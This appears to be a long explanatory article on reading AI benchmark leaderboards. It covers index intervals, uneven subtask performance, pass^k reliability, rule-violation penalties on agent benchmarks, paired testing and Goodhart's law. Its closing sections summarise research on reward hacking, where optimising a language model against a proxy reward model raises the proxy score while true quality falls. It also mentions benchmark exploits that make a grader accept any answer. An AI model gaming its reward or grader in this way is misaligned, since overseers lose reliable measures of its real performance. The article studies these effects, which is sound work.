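The formula has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes two points on the scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of the models that academic papers test, gives these as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index can compare models that were run on different tests, and keep using a test's old results after strong models score near its maximum. Such a saturated test has little effect on the comparison between leaders, because the curve is nearly flat there and the formula predicts almost the same score for a wide range of abilities.

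The choice of tests still matters. If half of them are in mathematics, the fitted ability will mostly reflect skill in mathematics. The method also gives a single number to a model that is strong at coding and weak at writing, even though no single value fits its results well.

A small gap means little on this scale because the published intervals are wide. In a table of models released up to June 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, with an interval from 158.4 to 170.3, and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, with one from 158.2 to 169.2. The 0.3-point gap is tiny beside intervals 11 or 12 points wide, though overlapping intervals alone don't rule out a real difference. Both intervals extend much further up than down, probably because there were too few very hard tests to measure how strong the models were.

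### The case for averages

Arbitrary weights matter less when the tests measure roughly the same thing, and there is good evidence that they partly do. Models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, and Gordienko and colleagues cite research that found that benchmark results are nearly one-dimensional in some cases. When *Frontier Lag* replaced the Epoch index with the Artificial Analysis index, its two main effects kept the same direction, even though the indices use different tests and methods. Averaging many tests reduces the influence of each test's peculiarities and keeps what the tests have in common.

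This supports large gaps much better than small ones. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of a common ability and an independent strength or weakness specific to that test. Let the specific part have a standard deviation of five points. Across all models, from the weakest to the strongest, the common part might have a standard deviation of 15 points. The correlation between two tests is the common part's share of the variance:

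15²/(15² + 5²) = 0.90

Among the few leading models, the common part might have a standard deviation of only two points. The correlation then falls to 2²/(2² + 5²), or 0.14, because the leaders differ so little in the common part that most of the differences between their scores are specific to particular tests. A high correlation across a whole leaderboard therefore doesn't show that the tests agree about the top places.

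With the weights of version 5, the specific parts would give the gap between two models a standard deviation of

5 × √2 × √(sum of w²) = 2.5 index points

An eight-point gap, like Gemini 4 Argon's deficit at launch, is more than three times that size, and another reasonable set of tests would very probably give the same order. A one-point gap is less than half that size, so other tests could easily reverse it. Adding more tasks to each existing test wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, which comes from the choice of tests. The five-point figure is an assumption, but the leaders do have different strengths. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53, GPT-6 Astra was ahead on terminal jobs and business workflows, and Claude Fable 5.1 on long office projects and scientific programming.

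Researchers also disagree about whether one common factor is enough. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compares a single index with statistical models with several factors, partly by leaving out one benchmark at a time and measuring how well the others predict it. For benchmarks of economically useful work, its structural and predictive tests gave conflicting results.

A buyer doesn't have to settle that question, because Artificial Analysis publishes the score for each test. A company that wants a model for terminal work can give that test most of the weight. On version 4.3, that weighting would have turned the tie into a clear lead for GPT-6 Astra. A consultancy with long office projects would have had reason to prefer Claude Fable 5.1.

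## Weak subtasks behind nearly equal averages

A buyer can give more weight to the tests that resemble their own work, but the score on each test is still an average over many tasks. Two models with the same score may fail on different tasks, and one may fail mostly on a single kind. A weak subtask, which some writers call a "sharp edge", is a narrow kind of task on which a model does far worse than its average score suggests.

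### Two models that average 90%

Suppose a benchmark covers ten areas of work, with equally many tasks in each. A steady model passes 90% of the tasks in every area. An uneven model passes 95% in nine areas and 45% in the tenth, so its average is also 90% ((9 × 95 + 45)/10). They tie on the leaderboard, but few users would find them equally useful. The table shows how many of 1,000 tasks each model fails, depending on how much of a user's work is in the tenth area.

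| Share of work in the tenth area | Steady model's failures | Uneven model's failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50 |
| 2% | 100 | 60 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 100 | 200 |

If all failures cost the same, the uneven model is better for anyone with less than 10% of their work in the tenth area. It can be the worse choice if failures there cost more. Suppose a firm does 2% of its work in the tenth area, and a failure costs $200 there and $10 elsewhere. Over 1,000 tasks, the steady model fails twice in the tenth area and 98 times elsewhere, which costs $1,380. The uneven model fails 11 times in the tenth area and 49 times elsewhere, which costs $2,690, almost twice as much despite fewer failures.

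If a share s of the work is in the tenth area, the two models' failures do the same total harm when a failure there is (1 − s)/(9s) times as harmful as a failure elsewhere. For s = 2%, this ratio is about 5.4.

A user who knows about the weak area can give those tasks to the steady model and the rest to the uneven one. If the work is split equally across the ten areas, the pair would pass 94.5% of tasks. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) studied the gains from combining models in this way, using 21 models and 16 benchmarks, and found that different models get different questions right. Its results are an upper limit because they assume a selector that always picks the right model and the right attempt. In practice, users often don't know where a model is weak, and *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that this can make a model hard to use productively even when it is very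 good on average.

### The worst area

The simplest measure to put beside the mean is the worst-area score, a model's lowest score in any area. It is 90% for the steady model and 45% for the uneven one. The worst-area score helps users who can't predict what work will come up, or who must avoid failing badly at any of it.

A low score in one area may only mean that the area is hard for every model. AutomationBench-AA, the index's benchmark of workflows across business apps, covers six departments. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports that models completed about a third of the objectives in finance tasks, compared with about 60% in support and operations. A good overall score is therefore not enough reason for a company to hand over its finance workflows, but this weakness doesn't show which model is better at them. To choose between models, the company needs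 to compare their scores on the finance tasks alone.

### Success on every attempt

Weaknesses can also appear as inconsistency. Suppose two models both pass 50% of attempts. The first always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest. The second has an independent 50% chance of passing on each attempt at any task. If a randomly chosen task is run 20 times, the first model has a 50% chance of passing every time, and the second has a chance of about one in a million.

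Researchers call this measure pass^k, the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed. It differs from pass@k, the probability that at least one of them does. If a model passes a task on c of n attempts, the usual estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n:

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

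*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten attempts at a task, for which pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. It interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, which is misleading for a single task. If the true success rate is 80% and the attempts are independent, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but one more success would raise this task's value from 2.2% to 20%, so the estimate is useful only when averaged over many tasks, as it is in the benchmark's score.

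*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. An attempt passed only if all the required records were correct and nothing else had changed. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 11 models eight times on each of 45 auditing tasks, also with all-or-nothing grading. The table shows some of the results.

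| Test | Model | Average of single attempts | Success on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks, 20 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Auditing, 8 attempts | GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |
| | Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |

On the business tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 were less than a point apart on single attempts, but GPT-6 Astra led by 29 points when a task counted only if the model passed all 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed nearly half the tasks every time and averaged about 22% on the rest, while Kimi K3 passed far fewer every time but averaged 48% on the rest. Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-6 Astra shrank from eight points on single attempts to less than one when all 20 had to pass. Some of the variation comes from the simulated customers, whose replies can differ between runs, but all the models faced the same kind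 of customer. Kimi K3 was also inconsistent on the auditing tasks, so a quirk of one benchmark is a less likely explanation.

The right measure depends on what happens after a failure. A programmer who can test the result and try again benefits from a model that succeeds occasionally. Qwen 3.8 27B passed 89% of the business tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 11% all 20 times. A company that lets a model process refunds unattended needs it to succeed every time. Some companies may also need consistent methods and costs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats these as separate parts of reliability because compliance is harder to check when a model's sequence of actions varies.

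None of the nine benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis index uses pass^k. The company averages repeated attempts, so a consistent model and an erratic one can get the same score. Artificial Analysis says it does use pass^5 for AA-AnalystAgent, a data-analysis benchmark outside the index.

### Zero for a forbidden action

An agent can complete a task and still do damage, such as emailing the wrong customer. AutomationBench-AA therefore gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a rule, however many objectives it completes.

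The penalty for breaking a rule lowers scores considerably. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 73% of objectives but scored 48.6%. By late November, Gemini 4 Neon was first on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, with 94% of objectives completed and a score of 79.3%. Gemini broke a rule on roughly one task in six, assuming it completed about the same share of objectives on those tasks as on the others.

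Models with similar scores can have different numbers of violations. In July, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 42.6% with 0.46 violations per task, and GPT-5.5 scored 42.1% with 0.66. The number of violations isn't enough by itself either. The small models Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-20b are among those with almost none, and a model that does very little has few chances to break a rule.

Even zero may be too high a score for an agent that deletes the wrong records. An agent that does nothing also gets zero, and most companies would much prefer that outcome. A company that knows how much harm such mistakes do can subtract points for them.

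### The weakest step in a chain

Many jobs consist of steps that must all succeed. If the steps fail independently and the model can't repair its mistakes, the chance of finishing is the product of the success rates:

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For a job with one step from each of the ten areas, the steady model finishes 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. The uneven model finishes 0.95⁹ × 0.45, or 28%. For a given average, the chance of finishing is highest when all the steps are equally reliable. Without the step from its weak area, the uneven model would finish 63% of the time, compared with 39% for the steady one.

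The whole job can't succeed more often than its weakest step. If the uneven model were perfect in the other nine areas, it would still finish only 45% of the ten-step jobs. Raising its weak step from 45% to 55% makes finishing the whole job 22% more likely in relative terms, while raising one strong step from 95% to 100% makes finishing the job only 5% more likely.

All-or-nothing grading multiplies success rates in the same way. GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long documents, has about 13 criteria per task. If the criteria were independent and equally difficult, a model that met each one 92% of the time would score about 33%, which was the best result when version 5 launched.

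### When a one-point gap is large

The same multiplication can make a small gap very important. A model that succeeds at 99% of steps finishes a 50-step job 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of the time. At 98% per step, the figure is 36%. The one-point gap grows to 24 points because the second model makes twice as many errors per step. The ratio of the error rates is therefore what matters for long jobs. A gap between 60% and 59% per step hardly changes the error rate, and either model would almost never finish 50 steps.

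Error correction reduces the better model's advantage. If both models notice and fix half their mistakes, they finish 78% and 61% of the jobs. If they fix nine out of ten, they finish 95% and 90%. Real agents check some of their work, so the simple product probably underestimates how often they finish long jobs.

Testing whole jobs can also take fewer test cases. Detecting the one-point gap on individual steps would take about 2,300 paired steps, by the sample-size formula. Detecting the 24-point gap on whole jobs would take about 64 paired jobs of 50 steps each. Each model would run 3,200 steps instead of 2,300, but a person would have to prepare and grade only 64 cases.

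A reader shouldn't compound a one-point gap on a composite index over many steps, because an index score isn't a success rate per step. Many of the index's tasks are also long chains of steps, so the score already includes the effect of compounding. On Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, a model can take up to 1,000 steps on one task.

### Weak spots in the leading models

Claude Opus 5 narrowly took first place on the index in July 2026. It answered seven percentage points more of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, which also include partial answers and refusals to answer.

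A hallucination rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 43% to 50% while its hallucination rate rises from 36% to 50%. Out of 100 questions, it now gives seven more correct answers and four or five more wrong ones. Some users would welcome that change, but a user who can't check the answers may not. Under version 5's weights, the gain in accuracy would add 0.7 index points and the higher hallucination rate would subtract 0.7, so the index wouldn't change.

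GPT-5.5 was a more extreme case. In April, when it led the index by three points, Artificial Analysis measured its accuracy at 57%, the highest of any model, and its hallucination rate at 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. For GPT-5.5, that works out at 37 wrong answers per 100 questions.

The updated test has a different leader on each of its three measures. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon the best net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. Someone who mainly needs a model to admit what it doesn't know could reasonably choose Gemini 4 Argon, although it launched eight points behind the index leader.

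ITHome pointed out that no model led all nine benchmarks in the October index. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, although its index score was only 46. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses the same harness, it scored 34%, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. This model's strong result on software tasks in a terminal would therefore mislead a buyer who needs it for science.

In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) found that the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but spread over 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amin relied largely on developers' self-reported scores, and because choosing the top five on one test guarantees close scores on that test but not on any other. GPQA Diamond also has only 198 questions, so chance alone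 would spread five equally good models over about five points if their errors were independent.

### The jagged frontier

Researchers often call this unevenness a "jagged frontier". The phrase comes from a 2023 field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to AI. The AI substantially improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The frontier is the line between these two groups, and it is jagged because people can't easily tell which side a task is on. The experiment measured people working with AI, while most later tests measure models working alone.

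*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on 615 questions from 18 business disciplines. The top models scored above 87% with partial credit. Difficulty varied far more between disciplines than between numerical and non-numerical questions, or between objective and subjective ones. Fewer than 7% of the questions were too hard for every model, so when one model failed a question, another could usually answer it.

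The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists long tasks, judging one's own certainty, and physical work among the areas where people still have an advantage over AI. Its figures for long tasks come from sources published in 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to current models. The evidence on physical work is newer. The 2026 edition of Stanford's *AI Index Report* says that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

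Uneven performance across tasks doesn't always change which model to choose, because one model can lead on all of them. The Decoder reported that when Artificial Analysis published indices for six industries in July, Claude Fable 5 led all six, while the order of the models below the top tier changed considerably between industries.

### Could the weak area be bad luck?

Subtask scores usually rest on few tasks, so some will look bad by chance. Suppose a model has a true pass rate of 90% in each of ten areas, and a benchmark has ten tasks per area. The chance of the model passing seven or fewer tasks is 7% in a given area, but 52% in at least one of the ten. A reader who looks for the worst area will therefore often mistake chance for a real weakness.

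Published breakdowns are often this small. Terminal-Bench-Science has nine tasks in engineering and eight in earth sciences. With eight tasks and a true success rate of 63%, the standard error is 17 points if repeated attempts at the same task always give the same result. AA-AnalystAgent has 80 tasks in 14 domains, an average of fewer than six per domain. The evidence for the weakness in finance on AutomationBench-AA is much stronger, because that benchmark averages about 110 tasks per department and the gap was around 27 points.

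One remedy is shrinkage, which moves each area's score toward the model's overall mean, and moves it further when the score rests on fewer tasks:

adjusted score = mean + B × (area score − mean)

B = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the area's score, and τ is the standard deviation of the model's true success rates across areas. To estimate τ², we subtract the average SE² from the variance of the observed area scores. Suppose the mean is 90%, τ is five points, and the model scores 60% in one area. The adjusted score is about 83% if that area has ten tasks and 68% if it has 100. Shrinkage works well when areas differ moderately, but it can hide a single severe weakness. With the same τ, it would raise the uneven model's 45% on ten tasks to 80%.

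Readers can also correct for the number of areas examined. With ten areas, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. A model with a true pass rate of 90% passes six or fewer of ten tasks 1.3% of the time and five or fewer 0.16% of the time, so only a score of 50% or lower counts as significant. The correction reduces false alarms but misses many real problems. It would catch the uneven model's weak area 74% of the time, but a milder weakness, with a true rate of 75%, only 8% of the time.

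The best way to check a suspected weakness is to test the model on new tasks from that area alone. This leaves only one comparison to make, and any bad luck in the original results doesn't count again. With 40 new tasks, a model with a true pass rate of 90% passes 32 or fewer about 4% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 75% does so 82% of the time.

Repeating old tasks isn't a substitute for adding new ones. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, includes a group of tasks labelled "divert". For 11 of the 13 agents, there was no task in this group on which they got every decision right in all three attempts. The best agent did so on only one task in nine. The repeats show that an unlucky run didn't cause the failures, but they don't show how the agents would do on other tasks of this kind. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*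 (2026) also notes that a score of zero doesn't prove a model can't do something. A model that succeeds 31% of the time will fail eight independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time.

### A paired test on one's own tasks

A company choosing between two models can avoid most of these problems by testing both on its own work:

1. Before running anything, decide how large a gap would justify the more expensive model. The figures below use ten percentage points.
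2. Draw about 200 tasks at random from recent work, so that the mix matches the real one. Don't pick tasks because the current model failed them, and spread them over as many projects or clients as possible.
3. Write down what counts as a pass for each task and which actions are forbidden. A forbidden action makes the attempt a failure, and a separate count shows how often it happens.
4. Run both models on every task with the same tools and limits, at effort settings that cost about the same or at the settings the company would actually use.
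5. Remove the models' names and grade the results in random order. If an AI does the grading, use one from neither developer, and have a person check a sample.
6. Count the tasks that only model A passed (b) and those that only model B passed (c). With n tasks, the gap is (b − c)/n. Its standard error is √(((b + c)/n − gap²)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side.
7. Call a tie if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10 points, and choose the cheaper model. Otherwise, if the interval excludes zero, the model ahead is better. If neither condition holds, the test is undecided, and the company can add tasks or keep its current model.

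If the models disagree on 20% of the 200 tasks, the results might look like this:

| Only A passed | Only B passed | Gap | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 18 | 2 points | −4.2 to +8.2 | Tie |
| 25 | 15 | 5 points | −1.2 to +11.2 | Undecided |
| 27 | 13 | 7 points | +0.9 to +13.1 | A is better |

At this rate of disagreement, the test classifies two equally good models as tied about 77% of the time and detects a true ten-point gap about 90% of the time. A five-point margin would require about four times as many tasks.

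Three or more attempts per task are worth making for work that will run unattended. The company can then replace each pass or fail in step 6 with the model's average on that task, and use the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n as the standard error. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves always, sometimes or never. It uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the number of successes on each task. This test accounts for the direction of each difference and its rank by size.

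The last check is for weak subtasks. If 200 tasks cover ten areas, each area has only about 20, which is too few to rely on. A low score in one area is therefore a reason to write 40 new tasks for it before deciding. Detecting rare forbidden actions requires a larger sample. A model that breaks no rules in 200 tasks could still break them in up to 1.5% of future tasks, which may be too often for an agent that can issue payments.

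## Goodhart's law: what optimising for a score does to it

A leaderboard score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for how well a model does useful work. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to lose its value as a measure once people optimise for it. Developers know which benchmarks the leaderboards use, and a higher score brings them customers and publicity, so they have a reason to optimise for it. A company that tests models on its own recent work has an advantage over every public leaderboard, because no developer has tuned a model for those tasks.

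### Where the law comes from

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy, in which the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Suppose a central bank notices that spending follows the amount of money in bank accounts, and limits that amount to control spending. Banks and their customers may then find other ways to lend and pay, which weakens the old relationship. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that such a regularity can be genuine. It fails because it depended on the institutions that existed when economists collected the data. Goodhart has called the law "a throwaway line in a speech", according to Radix UK's *Big data*.

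Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a similar argument about social programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more people base social decisions on a number, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples, retold in *Campbell's Law*, is a police force judged by the share of crimes it solves. Officers can raise that share by not recording a complaint until they have solved it. Campbell had presented a version of the paper in May 1974, so his statement may be older than Goodhart's.

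Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who published it in 1997. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and say Strathern made it popular. Goodhart wrote only that regularities tend to collapse, while the popular version allows no exceptions. Taken literally, it would mean that every leaderboard stops being a good measure as soon as developers care about their rank.

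### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. Regressional and extremal failures can occur when someone just picks the highest-scoring options, while causal and adversarial failures occur when someone acts on the system that produces the scores.

A regressional failure happens because choosing by score selects for the goal and also for everything else that raises the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best. The top model on a coding benchmark is probably good at coding and also happens to suit that benchmark's programming languages and projects. A regressional failure shows up as a lead that shrinks, but usually doesn't vanish,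 on a different test of the same skill.

Extremal failures occur when selection goes beyond the range in which the proxy was known to work. For example, wind gauges may read too low when the wind exceeds their design limit, so their readings stop tracking the damage. Suppose an AI grader gives longer reports better marks, and the longer reports from ordinary models are more thorough. A model that writes ten times as much may get the top mark for a report too long for any manager to finish. The sign of this failure is that scores and independent ratings of quality rise together in the middle of the leaderboard but not at the top.

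In a causal failure, someone raises the score without going through whatever linked it to the goal. For instance, a teacher who changes pupils' marks raises them without the pupils learning anything. On a leaderboard, practice with software work can improve a model's programming and also familiarise it with the command format of a benchmark's harness. A developer who trains the model on the format alone raises its score but not its programming ability. The sign of this failure is a jump on one benchmark after a change in training, with no similar jump on other tests of the same ability.

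An adversarial failure involves a second party with a different aim. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A leaderboard's operator wants to inform readers, but a developer wants to rank highly and can work on whatever the scoring rules reward, because it knows them in advance. If this has happened, the model improves only on tests the developer can see or influence, and it loses its advantage when the operator switches to private tasks.

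The same action can count as two kinds of failure. Training on a harness's format is a causal failure for a developer that uses the benchmark to guide its own research, and an adversarial one for a buyer whom the developer hopes to impress. A symptom alone also can't identify the mechanism, so *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the four categories as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses". A lower score on a new test could come from any of the four, or the new test could be harder.

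### How much a lead shrinks

For the regressional case there is an exact formula. Suppose that

score = ability + mismatch

Ability here means performance on the work a reader cares about, measured in the same units as the score. Mismatch is the part of the score that comes from how well a model happens to suit this test. We assume that ability and mismatch are independent and normally distributed across models, and that mismatch averages zero.

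The best straight-line prediction of ability from the score has a slope equal to the covariance of ability and score divided by the variance of the score. Mismatch is unrelated to ability, so this covariance is just var(ability). The variance of the score is var(ability) + var(mismatch). The slope is therefore

k = var(ability)/(var(ability) + var(mismatch))

and the prediction for one model is

expected ability = mean + k × (score − mean)

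With normal distributions, no other method of prediction does better than this line. When we subtract one model's prediction from another's, the mean cancels out:

expected difference in ability = k × gap

If the two variances are equal, k is one half, and a two-point lead in score implies an expected lead of one point in ability. The leader may also be the weaker model. If ability and mismatch both have a standard deviation of two points, the difference in ability behind a two-point lead has a mean of one point and a standard deviation of two, so the leader is better only 69% of the time.

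Unlike the winner's curse, this shrinkage doesn't go away with more tasks, because mismatch lies between the test and the goal. With chance error included, the slope becomes

k = var(ability)/(var(ability) + var(mismatch) + SE²)

With the same standard deviations and a standard error of 1.5 points, k is 0.39. Adding more tasks of the same kind could raise k to at most 0.50. Adding different kinds of test can raise it further. Averaging four tests with independent mismatches of the same size cuts var(mismatch) to a quarter, which raises k to 0.80 when chance error is negligible.

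The value of k also depends on which models we compare. In the earlier weighting example, the leaders' common ability has a standard deviation of two points and their test-specific strengths have a standard deviation of five, so a single test gives a k of only 0.14. The mix of tests in version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index reduces the second standard deviation to about 1.8 points, which raises k to 0.56. A one-point lead on the index would then correspond to an expected lead of a little over half a point in common ability.

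*Embedded Agency* calls regressional failure the easiest form to beat, because a reader who knows the variances can shrink the lead accordingly, though in practice a reader has to estimate them. The correlation between the test and a second one estimates k, the fraction of the lead to keep, if both measure the same goal and their mismatches with it are independent and about equally large. The correlation should be calculated across models of similar strength, because using the whole leaderboard would make k look too high.

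Under the formula's assumptions, a higher score never predicts lower ability. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the formula also holds approximately if ability is normal and mismatch is confined to a narrow range. Independence matters more. With a covariance of c between ability and mismatch, the formula in Majka and El-Mhamdi's analysis gives

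k = (var(ability) + c)/(var(ability) + var(mismatch) + 2c)

They assume that ability varies more than mismatch, which keeps k above zero. Without that assumption, k can be negative. Suppose developers of weaker models put more effort into the test, so that c is −1.5, while var(ability) is 1 and var(mismatch) is 4. Then k is −0.25, and a four-point lead suggests that the leader is one point worse.

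### When the mismatch has heavy tails

Values far from the average are extremely rare in a normal distribution. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the mismatch between score and ability is heavy-tailed and ability isn't, a very high score probably comes from a huge mismatch, and the model's ability may be ordinary.

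To see how this affects selection, suppose ability has a standard deviation of two points, and 1% of models exploit a flaw in the test that adds ten points to their score. The other models' scores match their ability exactly. Scores and abilities below are relative to those of a model of average ability that doesn't exploit the flaw.

| Score | Chance that the model uses the flaw | Expected ability |
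|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.1% | +4.0 |
| +6 | 11% | +4.9 |
| +8 | 95% | −1.5 |
| +10 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

A buyer who picks a model scoring +6 will probably do well, but insisting on +8 will probably lead to a model of below-average ability. Above +10, expected ability rises again because this flaw never adds more than ten points to a score. With a truly heavy tail, larger mismatches between score and ability are always possible, so expected ability does not recover as selection gets stricter.

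Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that expected ability falls back to the average of all models as the required score rises without limit, if four conditions hold:

- Ability and mismatch are independent.
- Average ability is finite.
- Mismatch is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent mismatches then exceeds a very high threshold about twice as often as a single one does.
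- High ability is much rarer than high mismatch. For some power p above 1, tᵖ × P(ability > t)/P(mismatch > t) approaches zero as t grows.

They also prove the opposite result for thin tails. Expected ability rises without limit if ability has no upper limit, mismatch is independent of ability, and the tail of mismatch falls so fast that, as t grows, the probability of exceeding t + 1 becomes negligible compared with that of exceeding t.

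El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied how well a proxy correlates with its goal among the top scorers. When the mismatch between the two is normally distributed, the correlation fades very slowly as selection becomes stricter. When the mismatch follows a power law with a thicker tail than ability, the correlation can become negative. They estimate that in the power-law case, selecting a group smaller than about the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the overall correlation is 0.99.

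A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so mismatch on a benchmark can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded quantity can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters. A single exploit that makes the grader accept any answer would have this effect, since it could put a weak model at the top of the leaderboard.

### A controlled experiment

A leaderboard shows a model's score but not its true ability, so nobody can watch the two diverge. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built an experiment in which they could measure both. They studied reward models, which are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers use these predictions to train language models, so a reward model's score is a proxy for what people want.

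Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in place of people. The experiment had four steps:

1. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. The researchers trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these choices. The proxies had between three million and three billion parameters.
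3. They optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score. One method, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The other, reinforcement learning, changes the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

As optimisation increased, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even while the proxy score was still rising. Two simple curves fitted the results:

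best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the change in the gold score. The variable d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. In the formula for reinforcement learning, R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

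For best-of-n, d depends only on the number of answers, n, because the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. When n is 1,000, d is 2.4, and when n is 60,000, d is 3.2. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Those predictions were successful, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

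Larger proxy models and more training data both raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at nearly the same d, although the researchers tried only two sizes.

The shrinkage formula can't explain the fall in the gold score, because under its assumptions a higher proxy score always predicts a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues expect most of the fall was extremal, because the optimised answers became unlike those the proxy was trained on, but the experiment didn't test this explanation separately. They also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the curves may not hold for much stronger models. Another limitation is that the gold model is only a stand-in for people.

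### What later work has found

True quality can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's choices. With GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality, the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so removing one known flaw in a proxy isn't necessarily enough to stop quality from falling.

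Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-n and several related methods, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on how the true reward varies with the proxy score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

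√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation can't raise the achievable gain and may reduce the actual one. Extra data helps very slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to four billion. The formula fitted the peak gold scores closely, but log M without the square root fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The slow growth is therefore better established than the formula's exact form. Both these experiments and the one from 2022 used a model in place of human judges.

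The evidence on heavy tails in reward models is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues generated 16,000 text sequences with a language model, and one reward model's scores for them were roughly normally distributed. The distribution was less clear for random text. Thin-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the error in them is also thin-tailed, and future reward models could behave differently.

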